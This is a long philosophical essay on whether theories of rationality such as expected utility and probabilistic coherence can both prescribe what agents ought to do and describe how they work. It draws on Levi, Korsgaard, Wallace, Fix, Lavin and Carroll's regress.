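# Theories of rationality as prescriptions and as mechanisms: what agents ought to do and what they are able to do

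## What is a theory of rationality for?

A theory of rationality is a set of principles about how a rational agent's beliefs, goals and choices fit together. An agent is anything that has beliefs and goals, or states that play the same role, and that chooses among options. People are agents, and philosophers often count institutions such as governments too. The principles are mostly formal. They allow an agent to have any goal and any opinion about tomorrow's weather, and rule out only certain combinations of beliefs, goals and choices.

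Most work on the subject starts from one such theory, in which beliefs follow the laws of probability and choices maximise expected utility. Economists use it to predict what people will buy, decision analysts use it to advise clients on hard choices, and philosophers use it to judge whether a choice was rational. It is not obvious that a single theory can do all of this or, in particular, that a theory of what an agent ought to do can also describe the mechanism that makes the agent do it.

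### Credences and coherence

Beliefs come in degrees. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew (2020) says he is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.001% confident that his lottery ticket will win. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1, so Pettigrew's credences are 0.7 and 0.00001. Some sets of credences look defective whatever the facts are. For example, nobody should be more confident that a person is over six feet tall than that they are over five feet tall, since anyone over six feet tall is also over five feet tall.

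An agent's credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states these laws as three axioms. No credence is below 0. Every tautology, a sentence that is true by its logical form alone, has credence 1. When two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. "It will rain or it will not rain" is a tautology, and its two halves cannot both be true, so a coherent agent's credences in them add up to 1. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.6, its credence in no rain is 0.4.

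Suppose instead that an agent cares only about money and has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. For this agent, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, because 0.6 × $1.00 = $0.60, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. The agent buys both tickets for $1.20, but exactly one will pay, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
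|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both tickets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

Philosophers call a set of bets with this property a Dutch book. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the same example with prices of 50 and 60 cents, where the loss is 10 cents. The loss always equals the amount by which the two prices together exceed a dollar. An agent whose credences add up to less than 1 also faces a sure loss. If its credence in each proposition is 0.3, it considers it fair to sell either ticket for 30 cents, so a bookmaker can buy both for 60 cents and collect a dollar.

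If an agent's betting prices break any of the axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which it loses for certain. Conversely, if its prices obey the axioms, no such set exists, given some restrictions on the kinds of bet. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this converse in 1955. The argument needs it because avoiding sure losses would be no reason to obey the axioms if agents who obeyed them were just as exposed. The term "coherent" comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who identified credences with betting prices and applied the term to credences that are safe from a Dutch book.

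It is less clear what the sure loss proves. An incoherent agent can decline to bet, and it may never meet a bookmaker who notices the incoherence. If somebody took the other side of the bets, the same prices would guarantee the agent a gain. So the problem with incoherence cannot be that it will cost the agent money. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later de Finetti, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and that reading seems to survive the objection better. As 1000-Word Philosophy observes, the agent accepts each bet on its own but would refuse the two together because they guarantee a loss, even though the combination is just the same two bets.

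The second axiom requires much more than the rain example suggests, because it covers every tautology, including those too long for anyone to check. An agent that has no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth may have good reason to give it a credence of 0.5, but if the sentence is a tautology, the agent is still incoherent.

### Expected utility

Coherent credences do not settle what to do. For that an agent also needs values, and expected utility theory combines the two. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent:

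EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o), the utility of o, is a number that measures the agent's preference for o. The theory requires the agent to choose an act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she ends up dry but encumbered whatever the weather (utility 5). If she leaves it, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she ought to take it.

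The utilities have to represent more than the order of her preferences. Her ranking of the outcomes would be the same if the numbers were 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free and dry. But taking the umbrella would then score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she ought to leave it at home. Defenders of the theory therefore treat utility much like temperature in degrees, where the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary but the relative sizes of the gaps between values are not.

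Preferences among gambles are enough to fix such a scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent ranks gambles by expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives as three:

- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences are transitive: if it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then it likes P at least as much as R.
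- **Continuity.** If Q lies between P and R in the agent's ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to the agent as Q.
- **Independence.** If the agent likes P at least as much as Q, that order survives when the same share of a third gamble R dilutes both.

Coherence in the wide sense means that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability and its preferences satisfy axioms like these. The theorem concerns only the pattern of the preferences. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it computed expected utilities, but it may never multiply a probability by a utility. Saying that an agent "follows" expected utility theory can therefore mean either that its choices fit the pattern or that it uses the rule to make them.

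Expected utility theory with coherent credences is an ideal theory, in that it sets no limit on the agent's computing power. Real agents are finite, with limited time, memory and computing power. According to the instalment of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) on rivals to expected utility theory, the main challenges to the theory come from infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Those disputes are about which preferences are rational. The purpose of a theory of rationality is a separate question, which also arises for the rivals.

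### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive theories

People often depart from expected utility theory, and whether that counts against the theory depends on what the theory is for. The standard terms for these different purposes owe much to Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*. In their terms, a descriptive theory describes how people actually think and choose, and is judged by whether it matches their observed choices. A normative theory describes how an idealised, super-intelligent agent would choose, one without anxieties, shifting values or trouble with arithmetic. It is judged by whether it gives an acceptable idealisation of rational choice. Prescriptive work, in their narrow sense, aims to help real people choose better, and is judged by whether they do.

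They illustrate the difference with a study in which McNeil and colleagues asked more than a thousand patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it, 70 are alive after one year and 38 after five years. For treatment B the figures are 100, 79 and 26. One group saw these survival figures. Another group saw the same outcomes described as deaths, such as 10 deaths during treatment A and none during treatment B. In the first group 37% preferred treatment B, compared with 61% in the second.

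The usual normative theory does not allow for such an effect, since the two descriptions contain the same information. A descriptive theory has to explain why a quarter of the answers shifted. An adviser has to decide how to present the information to a patient. When McNeil and colleagues showed both formats at once, the answers were close to those of the group that had seen only the death figures. Most people who learned that their answers were inconsistent were inclined to change one but did not know which.

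The same lapse can therefore count in different ways. Suppose one gamble is formed from another by moving some probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Under the principle of stochastic dominance, the improved gamble is the better choice. Bell and colleagues treat a violation of this principle as a counterexample to any normative theory that allows it, an observation for a descriptive theory to explain, and a challenge for anyone who gives advice. An argument against a theory in one role therefore may not count against it in another.

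In practice, the purposes of these theories overlap. Economists use idealised models, in which every agent maximises its own expected utility, to describe real markets to a first approximation. They argue that a few people would profit from anyone who strayed too far from this ideal, and that the rest would learn. Advisers cannot simply infer a client's probabilities and utilities from past behaviour. Bell and colleagues call the idea that these numbers exist deep down a "Platonic myth". The adviser and the client have to construct them. The client compares a few simple hypothetical outcomes, finds that the comparisons conflict, and revises them until they are consistent.

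The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality points out that arithmetic is a clearer example of the same division. Peano's axioms set the standard for correct sums, but they don't describe how children add, and no teacher would use them as advice for a class. A good curriculum takes the standard as given, but how it teaches addition depends on facts about the learners.

Many writers use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably. Bell and colleagues knew this, and said in a footnote that their own usage applied only to that chapter. From here on, a theory is "prescriptive", in the wider, common sense, if it states what an agent ought to do, however hard that may be. Help adapted to real people is called "practical advice". "Descriptive" covers theories of how agents actually behave and theories of how their machinery works.

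### Levi's list of uses

Bell and colleagues sorted theories by the test each has to pass. In *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1993) distinguishes several purposes for which people use principles of rationality.

People use principles of rationality to explain and predict behaviour. If an observer sees the walker pick up her umbrella, knows her utilities and assumes that she maximises expected utility, the observer can infer something about her credences. With the first set of numbers above, taking the umbrella is the better act only if her credence in rain is more than one half. An observer who also knows her credences can predict whether she will take the umbrella. Donald Davidson held, as Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory*, that one can infer a person's beliefs and desires from her actions only by assuming that they fit together more or less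 rationally.

The same principles can also set what Levi calls standards of rational health, or serve as blueprints for rational automata. One natural reading of the first phrase is medical, with someone examining an agent from outside, comparing it with the standard and perhaps recommending a remedy. An engineer uses a blueprint to build a machine whose choices conform to the principles. In both cases, someone other than the agent uses the principles. The automaton need not contain any statement of them.

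Agents also use a theory of rationality to criticize themselves. When perplexed about a decision, they look to its principles for guidance in regulating their own attitudes and conduct. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain notices that they add up to 1.2, counts this as its own fault and tries to revise them. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would be coherent, but so would the reverse, so the agent has to go back to its evidence about the weather to choose between them.

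Within the prescriptive uses, Thoma draws a related distinction between using a theory to make a choice and using it to judge one. Her example is a person deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. The year is worth 200 to her if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying at home. She can do this calculation to decide, or a third party can do it afterwards to judge her choice. By the third party's standard, going to sea was rational even if she went on a whim. Expected utility theory could therefore be a good standard for judging choices but a bad guide to making them, if most people estimate expected utilities badly and do better with simple rules of thumb.

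Thoma's point and the account by Bell and colleagues both leave the different uses compatible in principle, since one theory might do best on several different tests. Levi, however, claims that the principles an agent uses to criticise itself cannot also serve as laws that explain or predict its behaviour, or as an engineer's design for a rational machine. His argument depends on what an agent can believe about its own coming choice while it is still deliberating, and we should not give the claim much credit before examining that argument.

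Levi adds a qualification in a note that if we completely satisfied the principles, self-criticism would be pointless, the principles would explain our behaviour, and "rational angels would be rational automata". He says that otherwise we would think the principles defective as norms. The incompatibility therefore seems to concern agents that can fall short of the principles.

On Levi's view, the principles are false as descriptions of human beings. In *The mind we do not change*, Hinzen agrees that there is no reason to lower the standard because people miss it, but he objects that this view leaves nobody with a framework for explaining what people do and reduces the empirical study of the mind to a clinical study of its failures. He would rather treat human reason as a natural capacity that can be investigated in the way that the capacity for language is. His objection is a reason to want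 a descriptive theory of reasoning, but it does not show that the descriptive theory and the norm must be the same.

### The problem

An agent might be built so that it always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Its designer would have used expected utility theory as a blueprint, and an observer could use it to predict what the agent will do. But it is hard to see what the theory could prescribe to the agent itself, since telling it to maximise expected utility would change nothing it does, and none of its acts could count as a mistake. Levi (2007) describes one form of this worry in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Available options are the acts that an agent takes to be open to it, and admissible options are the available ones that the theory permits. If the two sets always coincide, the principles of choice are only "vacuously applicable".

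In *Rationality and commitment*, an essay in his collection *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), Levi argues that finite agents cannot satisfy even weak principles of coherence. People and institutions lack the memory, computing capacity, emotional or institutional stability, and freedom from self-deceit that they would need. He compares beliefs and values to religious vows, which often bring obligations that only an angel could fulfil.

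Some of the apparent excess is easy to remove. Nobody has to compute a number to the hundredth decimal place when two places will do, and in the *Introduction* to the same collection Levi grants that agents are obliged to recognise what their beliefs imply only when and as far as the need arises. But he sees no upper bound on the complexity of the problems an agent may have to face, so an agent can need to recognise more than it is able to. The economist Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", proposed fitting the standard to the agent's actual capacities instead. If the standard is left unchanged, the theory seems to prescribe the impossible. An agent would be at fault for having a credence of 0.5 in a tautology even when no reasoning it was capable of could have shown it that the sentence was a tautology.

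## Can a rule bind an agent that cannot break it?

An agent that always chooses the act with the highest expected utility resembles the divine or "holy" will in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which by its nature wills whatever the moral law requires. Kant writes that no imperatives hold for such a will, because "ought" is out of place where willing already agrees with the law. For him, an imperative is a command of reason that applies only to those who might do otherwise, such as human beings, whose inclinations often conflict with the law.

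In the same passage (4:414 in the standard numbering), Kant says that a perfectly good, or holy, will stands under the objective laws of the good just as an imperfect will does. It lacks only what he calls necessitation, the constraint that a law places on an imperfect will. The same law therefore describes how a holy will acts and prescribes how a human will ought to act. Asking whether a rule binds an agent that cannot break it may mean asking whether the rule is the right standard for judging the agent, or whether it can guide the agent. Kant seems to think that the law is the right standard for judging a holy will but cannot guide it.

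### Taking the means to one's ends

Most philosophers who reject Kant's moral law still accept the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks what makes this a requirement. She argues that the tradition descending from David Hume cannot explain how the principle could guide anyone.

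On a simple Humean view, nobody can break the instrumental principle, which tells people to take the means to their ends. A person's end, on this view, is whatever she wants most, and what she does shows what she wants most. Suppose that a woman says she wants to be healthy and believes that she must exercise to be healthy, but spends every evening on the sofa. She seems to break the principle, but on this view her end is rest, and lying on the sofa is a good means to it. If she had gone running, her end would have been health, and running would have been a good means to that. Since whatever she does counts as taking the means to her end, the principle favours no act over any other and cannot guide her.

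Expected utility theory also becomes impossible to violate if an observer infers an agent's utilities from the choice under examination, because any single choice maximises expected utility for some set of utilities. The theory rules out any choices only if the utilities stay fixed over several of them. It then rules out, for example, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Korsgaard concludes that an end must be something the agent wills, which means something the agent has set herself to bring about. A person can will an end and still shrink from the means. As *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) puts it, imperatives "are addressed to beings who may follow them or not". The essay also defends a more ambitious claim, that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they ought to have. The example of the woman on the sofa does not support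 that claim, which needs a separate argument.

Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?*, an essay from the early 2000s, applies the same test to the instrumental principle. Finlay agrees with Kant that a command must be possible to violate, and adds that a command of reason must also be one that people can reasonably be expected to obey. If the principle covers everything a person desires, it is easy to violate but unreasonable to demand. Someone may value world peace, believe that the only means to it is to slaughter half the world's population, and rightly do nothing. If the principle covers only the ends a person is pursuing, the demand is reasonable but hard to violate, because someone who does not even try to take the necessary means is hardly pursuing the end. Finlay concludes that no version of the principle meets both conditions and that the supposed norm is "a mere phantasm of our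 confusion".

This dilemma works only if willing an end must mean either desiring it or pursuing it. Intending an end seems to fall between the two. Finlay himself points out that someone who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow is not yet pursuing anything, though the decision has put her in some state that can produce the effort in the morning. Whether the dilemma holds therefore depends largely on what it is to will an end.

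### Wallace on choosing what one does not endorse

For Korsgaard, to choose an act is to accept a "law", a general principle about which features of the situation give one a reason for the act. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, objects that this leaves no room for akrasia, acting against one's better judgment. Korsgaard says that an akratic agent makes an exception for the moment. Wallace replies that the agent either believes the exception is permissible, and so is no longer acting against her judgment, or violates a principle she accepts, in which case choosing cannot be the same as accepting a principle.

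Korsgaard had argued that a choice belongs to an agent only if the agent could fail to carry it out, and that a general principle makes failure possible. Wallace agrees that the agent must be able to fail, but thinks a plan is enough to make that possible. In his main example, someone in a spiteful mood resolves to burn all of a roommate's books without believing that this is good in any way. She could still fail to carry out her plan, for instance by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen.

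Belief seems to differ from choice. It is paradoxical to say "P is true, but I don't believe it", but not to say "I really ought to do x, but I'm going to do y". Wallace infers that believing something commits a person to its truth, but that choosing something does not commit her to its value.

The instrumental principle still applies to people who disapprove of their own ends. Wallace describes someone who decides at midnight, against her better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum, and tracks down the one shop in town that is open. This takes practical intelligence, which he calls cleverness. If she kept the intention but didn't look for a shop, she would be irrational in a further way. Yet it would be odd to conclude that she has a good reason to buy rum.

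Wallace therefore reads the principle as a constraint on combinations of attitudes. It forbids her to intend to buy the rum while believing that she must find an open shop to do so and not intending to find one. She can comply by looking for a shop or by giving up the plan. People do seem to have the forbidden combination sometimes. If so, the principle can satisfy both of Finlay's tests, because people can break it and it never requires anyone to pursue an end that they ought to abandon.

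### The error condition

Philosophers have generalized Kant's remark into the error condition, which holds that a principle is a norm for an agent only if the agent can violate it. Fix uses it in *The Error Condition* (2020) to distinguish norms from descriptions. If fruit fell faster than a formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation would be false, but someone who drives on the left on Route 66 does not make American traffic law false. The error condition is the counterpart of the more familiar idea that "ought" implies "can", which holds that a principle is a norm for an agent only if the agent can follow it.

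How demanding the condition is depends on who has to be capable of the error, and on what kind of error it has to be. Fix takes the main distinctions from Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*:

- On the logical reading, some possible agent must be able to violate the principle, though not necessarily this one.
- On the weak reading, this agent must be able to violate it, if only because of some defect in its reasoning about the facts.
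- On the strong reading, this agent must be capable of a basic practical error, one that does not derive from bad reasoning about the facts. The woman who knows that she has to exercise, still wills to be healthy and stays on the sofa makes an error of this kind.

The strong reading entails the weak one, which entails the logical one. The three differ on which agents a principle can apply to.

| Can the principle be a norm for this agent? | Logical reading | Weak reading | Strong reading |
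|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that cannot err at all | Yes | No | No |
| An agent that errs only through bad reasoning about the facts | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person who can knowingly neglect the means to her end | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Korsgaard's argument against the Humeans needs only the logical reading. If a person's ends are whatever her conduct shows them to be, no possible agent could violate the instrumental principle. The argument therefore does not show that a particular agent must be fallible for the principle to apply to it.

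Lavin thinks the strong reading is false. One of his objections, as Fix reports it, is that a perfectly rational agent always acts correctly, so on the strong reading the principles of reason would not apply to her. If a person trained herself to reason better and better until she could no longer err, it would be strange for the principles to stop applying to her just when she had fully mastered them.

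Lavin's other objection concerns what it is to be an agent. He accepts that the capacity to act is partly the capacity to follow certain principles, and that this explains why agents are committed to following them. But if it were also partly the capacity to violate those principles, it would no longer explain why agents are committed to following them rather than violating them. Lavin therefore keeps only the logical reading.

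Fix thinks the objection is sound and also refutes the weak reading, but that Lavin is wrong about its source. Suppose complying and deviating were two activities, each with its own capacity. The agent would need to know which capacity to exercise, and any answer would be another principle that she could again comply with or deviate from. She would end up with either the instruction "comply or deviate", which nobody can break, or "comply and deviate", which nobody can follow.

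Fix's solution is to deny that an error is a separate activity. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 instead of 54 has used her capacity to add, but badly. She has no second capacity for adding wrongly that she has just used well. On this view the possibility of error comes with having a capacity, because a capacity is something one can develop and exercise well or badly. Fix contrasts capacities with mere potentials, such as a person's potential to explode, which nobody realises well or badly.

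This makes it easier to keep apart two ideas of perfection. An agent might never err although it could, and on Fix's reading it seems that the principles of reason would still be norms for it. An agent that could not err in any circumstances is a harder case. If the possibility of error comes with every capacity, such an agent has no capacity to reason in Fix's sense, and the principles would describe it much as the law of gravity describes falling fruit. (Whether an agent can be certain, while deliberating, that it will not err is a different question, and Levi thinks that it cannot.)

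The logical reading seems right for principles used to judge agents. An engineer can check an automaton against expected utility theory even if this automaton cannot violate it, because a badly built one could. For principles used to guide agents, a reading closer to the weak or the strong one is more plausible, since advice cannot help an infallible automaton. Lavin's perfectly rational agent is a counterexample only if being subject to reason means being correctly judged by reason's standards.

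### Constitutivism and bad action

Lavin and Fix both assume constitutivism, the idea that the nature of agency settles which principles agents ought to follow. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, defines it as the view that certain normative claims are justified by the fact that agents commit themselves to those claims simply by acting.

The view is appealing because it would give an answer to anyone who asks why they should be rational. Korsgaard usually compares acting to building a house. A house has to give shelter from the weather, so anyone building one is trying to make something that does this, and has failed as a builder if it lets in the rain. Similarly, she thinks, anyone who acts is trying to be the cause of some end. To be its *cause*, the agent has to take effective means, which is the instrumental principle. For the cause to be *herself*, and not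 just an impulse within her, she has to act on a principle that she could will as a universal law, which is Kant's categorical imperative.

But if conforming to a principle is part of what makes something an action, nothing that violates the principle can be an action, and bad actions are impossible. The philosopher Peter Railton compares this to finding that a metal sample has atomic number 82, which makes it a different metal rather than defective gold. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, states that any account of norms must allow a norm to apply to something that does not satisfy it.

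*How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard, 2024) discusses Kant's claim that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power. Kant calls this claim analytic, meaning that it is true by virtue of its concepts. Korsgaard finds it misleading to call particular instrumental imperatives analytic, because that suggests that nobody could fail to conform to them, and then they would not be imperatives. She prefers to say that taking the means is constitutive of willing, and that not every attempt at willing succeeds.

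Constitutivists usually rely on the fact that attempts can succeed to different degrees. A draughty house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house until it hardly shelters anyone at all. Likewise, Korsgaard says, an irrational or immoral act is a defective act, in which the agent unifies herself as the single author of what she does, but does so badly.

The answer works only if conformity to the principle comes in degrees. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution* (2009), questions whether it does for the categorical imperative. On Korsgaard's own argument, an agent either wills her principle as a universal law or is a "mere heap" of impulses, with no obvious middle ground. Unity does come in degrees, and Korsgaard can say that some principles unify an agent better than others. But unity would then be a standard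 beyond the categorical imperative, and she would need another argument that it is part of what agency is.

Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, adds that people who do evil things often plan them carefully and seem to be fully unified agents. She compares morality to chess. If a player moves a pawn the wrong way once, her opponent will correct the mistake, but if she keeps doing it, the opponent will eventually conclude that she has stopped playing chess. Similarly, Pauer-Studer argues, a person remains a moral agent if they break moral rules occasionally, but not if they reject them altogether. This makes bad action possible, but only by treating the categorical imperative as constitutive of moral practice rather than of agency as such, so it doesn't explain why someone should take part in that practice.

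The appeal to degrees fits coherence better than it fits the categorical imperative. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain exceed the required total of 1 by 0.2, while credences of 0.51 in each exceed it by only 0.02. A constitutivist about credence could say that a state counts as a credence only if it belongs to a roughly coherent set, and that full coherence is the standard for all such sets.

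Even where the degrees are clear, Lindeman objects to the constitutivists' assumption that a thing must satisfy the norms of its kind to some minimal degree to belong to the kind at all. She calls this the Threshold Commitment and finds it in Korsgaard, who says a sufficiently outdated encyclopedia is no longer an encyclopedia but "just a compendium of nineteenth-century opinion". People do say that a cup of coffee is so bad it isn't even coffee. If the Threshold Commitment were true of coffee, they could be literally right, because a liquid could stop being coffee just by being bad enough.

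Lindeman objects only to thresholds that require a thing to be good enough to belong to its kind, not to thresholds for membership in general. Coffee does not need to be good enough to count as coffee, since somebody only has to have brewed it from coffee beans, however badly. For agents, the Threshold Commitment has an awkward consequence. A person who reasons badly is open to criticism, but if her reasoning got still worse, she would at some point stop being an agent, and the norms would no longer apply to her. A constitutivist could avoid this by defining agency without specifying how well an agent must reason, but would then have to explain why such an agent ought to reason well, which is the question constitutivism was meant to answer.

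### Why care about being an agent?

David Enoch raises a different objection to constitutivism in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He grants, for the sake of argument, that every agent has the aim constitutivists attribute to it, and asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who behaves very much like an agent but lacks this aim. If a constitutivist tells her that she is not really acting, she can reply that she is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Similarly, the rules of chess give a reason to try for checkmate only to somebody who has a reason to play.

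Defenders reply that nobody can opt out of agency as one can opt out of chess. According to the critical notice, Korsgaard holds that choosing not to act is itself a kind of action. Somebody who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. This shows that the shmagent is in an odd position if she joins the argument. It is less clear that it gives her a reason to do well at something she cannot stop doing, since a person who could not stop playing chess might still see no point in winning.

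The reply also limits what constitutivists can include in agency, because the less an activity demands, the more plausible it is that nobody can escape it. Enoch and the philosopher Kieran Setiya share a worry that Lindeman summarises as a dilemma. The starting point is either too thin to yield all the norms that constitutivists want or too rich to be uncontroversial. Perhaps everyone who asks a question has to take some means to some ends, but it is much harder to believe that asking a question commits everyone to having coherent credences in every proposition.

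### How rational does a believer have to be?

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett make rationality a condition of having beliefs at all. Davidson considers an interpreter who has to work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time. If the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can take it to mean that it is raining, but only by assuming that the speaker usually notices rain and believes what she sees. Her belief also has to fit with others, such as the belief that rain makes things wet, or there would be no reason to think it was about rain. Davidson thinks that a creature whose states did not mostly fit together in this way would have no beliefs for an interpreter to discover.

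Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if an observer can reliably predict what it does by taking what he calls the intentional stance. The observer works out which beliefs and goals the system ought to have in its situation, then predicts that it will do what is rational given them. Davidson's and Dennett's claims are mainly about when it is true to say that something has beliefs. They do not by themselves give anyone a reason to be rational.

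Both views leave room for a good deal of irrationality. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Davidson discusses a case from Freud. A man in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so nobody else will trip. On the way home he begins to worry that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he goes back and returns it to the path. He has a reason for each act. Davidson says that going back was irrational if the man also judged that, all things considered, it was not worth doing. An interpreter can identify this as an error because so much else about the man makes sense. He believes that branches trip people up, he doesn't want anyone to fall, and he knows the way to the park.

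In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer too little change. If someone points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be embarrassed and pay the difference, and we can easily say what he believed and where he went wrong. If he kept insisting that the change was right, however often someone counted the coins in front of him, we could no longer be sure what he believed about the coins, or whether he understood what change is.

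Neither Davidson nor Dennett gives a number for how rational an agent must be to have beliefs and desires, and it is hard to see how there could be one. Ordinary incoherence is well within the limit. The people in McNeil's lung cancer study gave answers that depended on the wording, but nobody doubts that they had beliefs about the treatments and wanted to live. Davidson and Dennett exclude only an agent that breaks most of the principles most of the time. An agent may still be able to break any one of them on a particular occasion, which is all that even the strong reading of the error condition requires.

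To this extent one theory can serve both purposes. An interpreter uses it as a rough description of what people think and do, and those people can use it as a standard where the description fails. But the theory interpreters need is much weaker than the ideal one. To understand a speaker, they have to assume that she draws the more obvious consequences of her beliefs, but not that she recognises every tautology.

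## What makes an agent follow a principle it accepts?

Drawing even an obvious consequence takes a step of thought, and people sometimes fail to take it. A person may accept two premises, accept that they imply a conclusion, and still not believe the conclusion. Pointing out a further principle may not lead her to believe it either, a difficulty that Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, raised in a short dialogue published in 1895.

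### Carroll's regress

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes three sentences from a proof by Euclid:

- **A.** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, the sentence "If A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise agrees, has him write C down as a third premise, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, but that claim is a new conditional, D, "If A, B and C are true, Z must be true". Somebody who failed to see that D is true could accept A, B and C without accepting Z. The Tortoise grants D too. Achilles thinks he has now won, because if the Tortoise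 still refused, "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it". The Tortoise has him write down another premise, E, "If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true". When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached step 1,001.

The conditionals follow a pattern. If C₁ is the first of them, then:

C₁ = if A and B, then Z

Cₙ₊₁ = if A and B and C₁ and … and Cₙ, then Z

Each added premise is longer than the one before, and the series never ends. None of them strengthens the argument, since A and B already entail Z. C might help a reader who had not noticed the entailment, but the Tortoise has noticed it and says so. The Tortoise still doesn't infer Z, and accepting another sentence is no substitute for inferring. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something". *What the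 Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017) reports that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

Achilles also wrongly assumes that if A and B entail Z, anyone who accepts A and B ought to accept Z. If the Tortoise had measured the two sides and found that one was longer, A and B would still entail Z, but the sensible response would be to doubt A or B. A rule of logic is about which sentences follow from which. What a person should believe depends on a further principle, and even a person who accepts that principle may not do what it requires.

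### Recognising that a principle applies

The same regress arises for action. The walker from the umbrella example accepts that she ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and she concludes from her calculation that she ought to take the umbrella. She could still walk out without it. Adding the principle "I ought to do what I conclude I ought to do" would not guarantee that she takes the umbrella, because she could accept that principle, conclude from it that she ought to take the umbrella, and still leave it behind.

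Some philosophers nevertheless accept the guidance condition, on which a person acts for a reason only if she recognises some consideration as a reason and this recognition motivates her. Korsgaard supports it with an example from Thomas Nagel. A man has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink and believes a pencil sharpener is in front of him. His desire and belief cause the act but do not make sense of it. Korsgaard says he would be no more rational if conditioning had made him put the coin in a drinks machine instead. She thinks he has to see for himself how the belief and the desire support the act.

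Peter Railton objects that conditioning could produce the recognition as well. The man might have a conditioned tendency to judge that his thirst is a reason to put a coin in the machine. To rule this out, he would have to recognise a reason for making that judgment, but conditioning could have produced this second recognition too. If every act of recognition requires another, nobody ever acts for a reason.

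Korsgaard can reply that the regress stops at principles that are constitutive of action, such as the instrumental principle, because anyone who acts at all is already following them and has nothing further to recognise. But following the instrumental principle may itself require recognising that it applies. If it does, the regress continues. If it doesn't, a person can be active and rational in following a principle without such recognition, and it is hard to see why she couldn't act for an ordinary reason in the same way. A defender of the guidance condition could say that reasons and constitutive principles are different, but Korsgaard's worry was that the man's behaviour might agree with reason by accident, and a person's pattern of judgments could agree with the instrumental principle by accident too.

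It seems better to give up the guidance condition. Railton thinks an agent is the whole system, including her beliefs and desires, rather than a manager who stands apart from them and supervises them. When the system works properly, she is the one acting.

### Dispositions that work without being consulted

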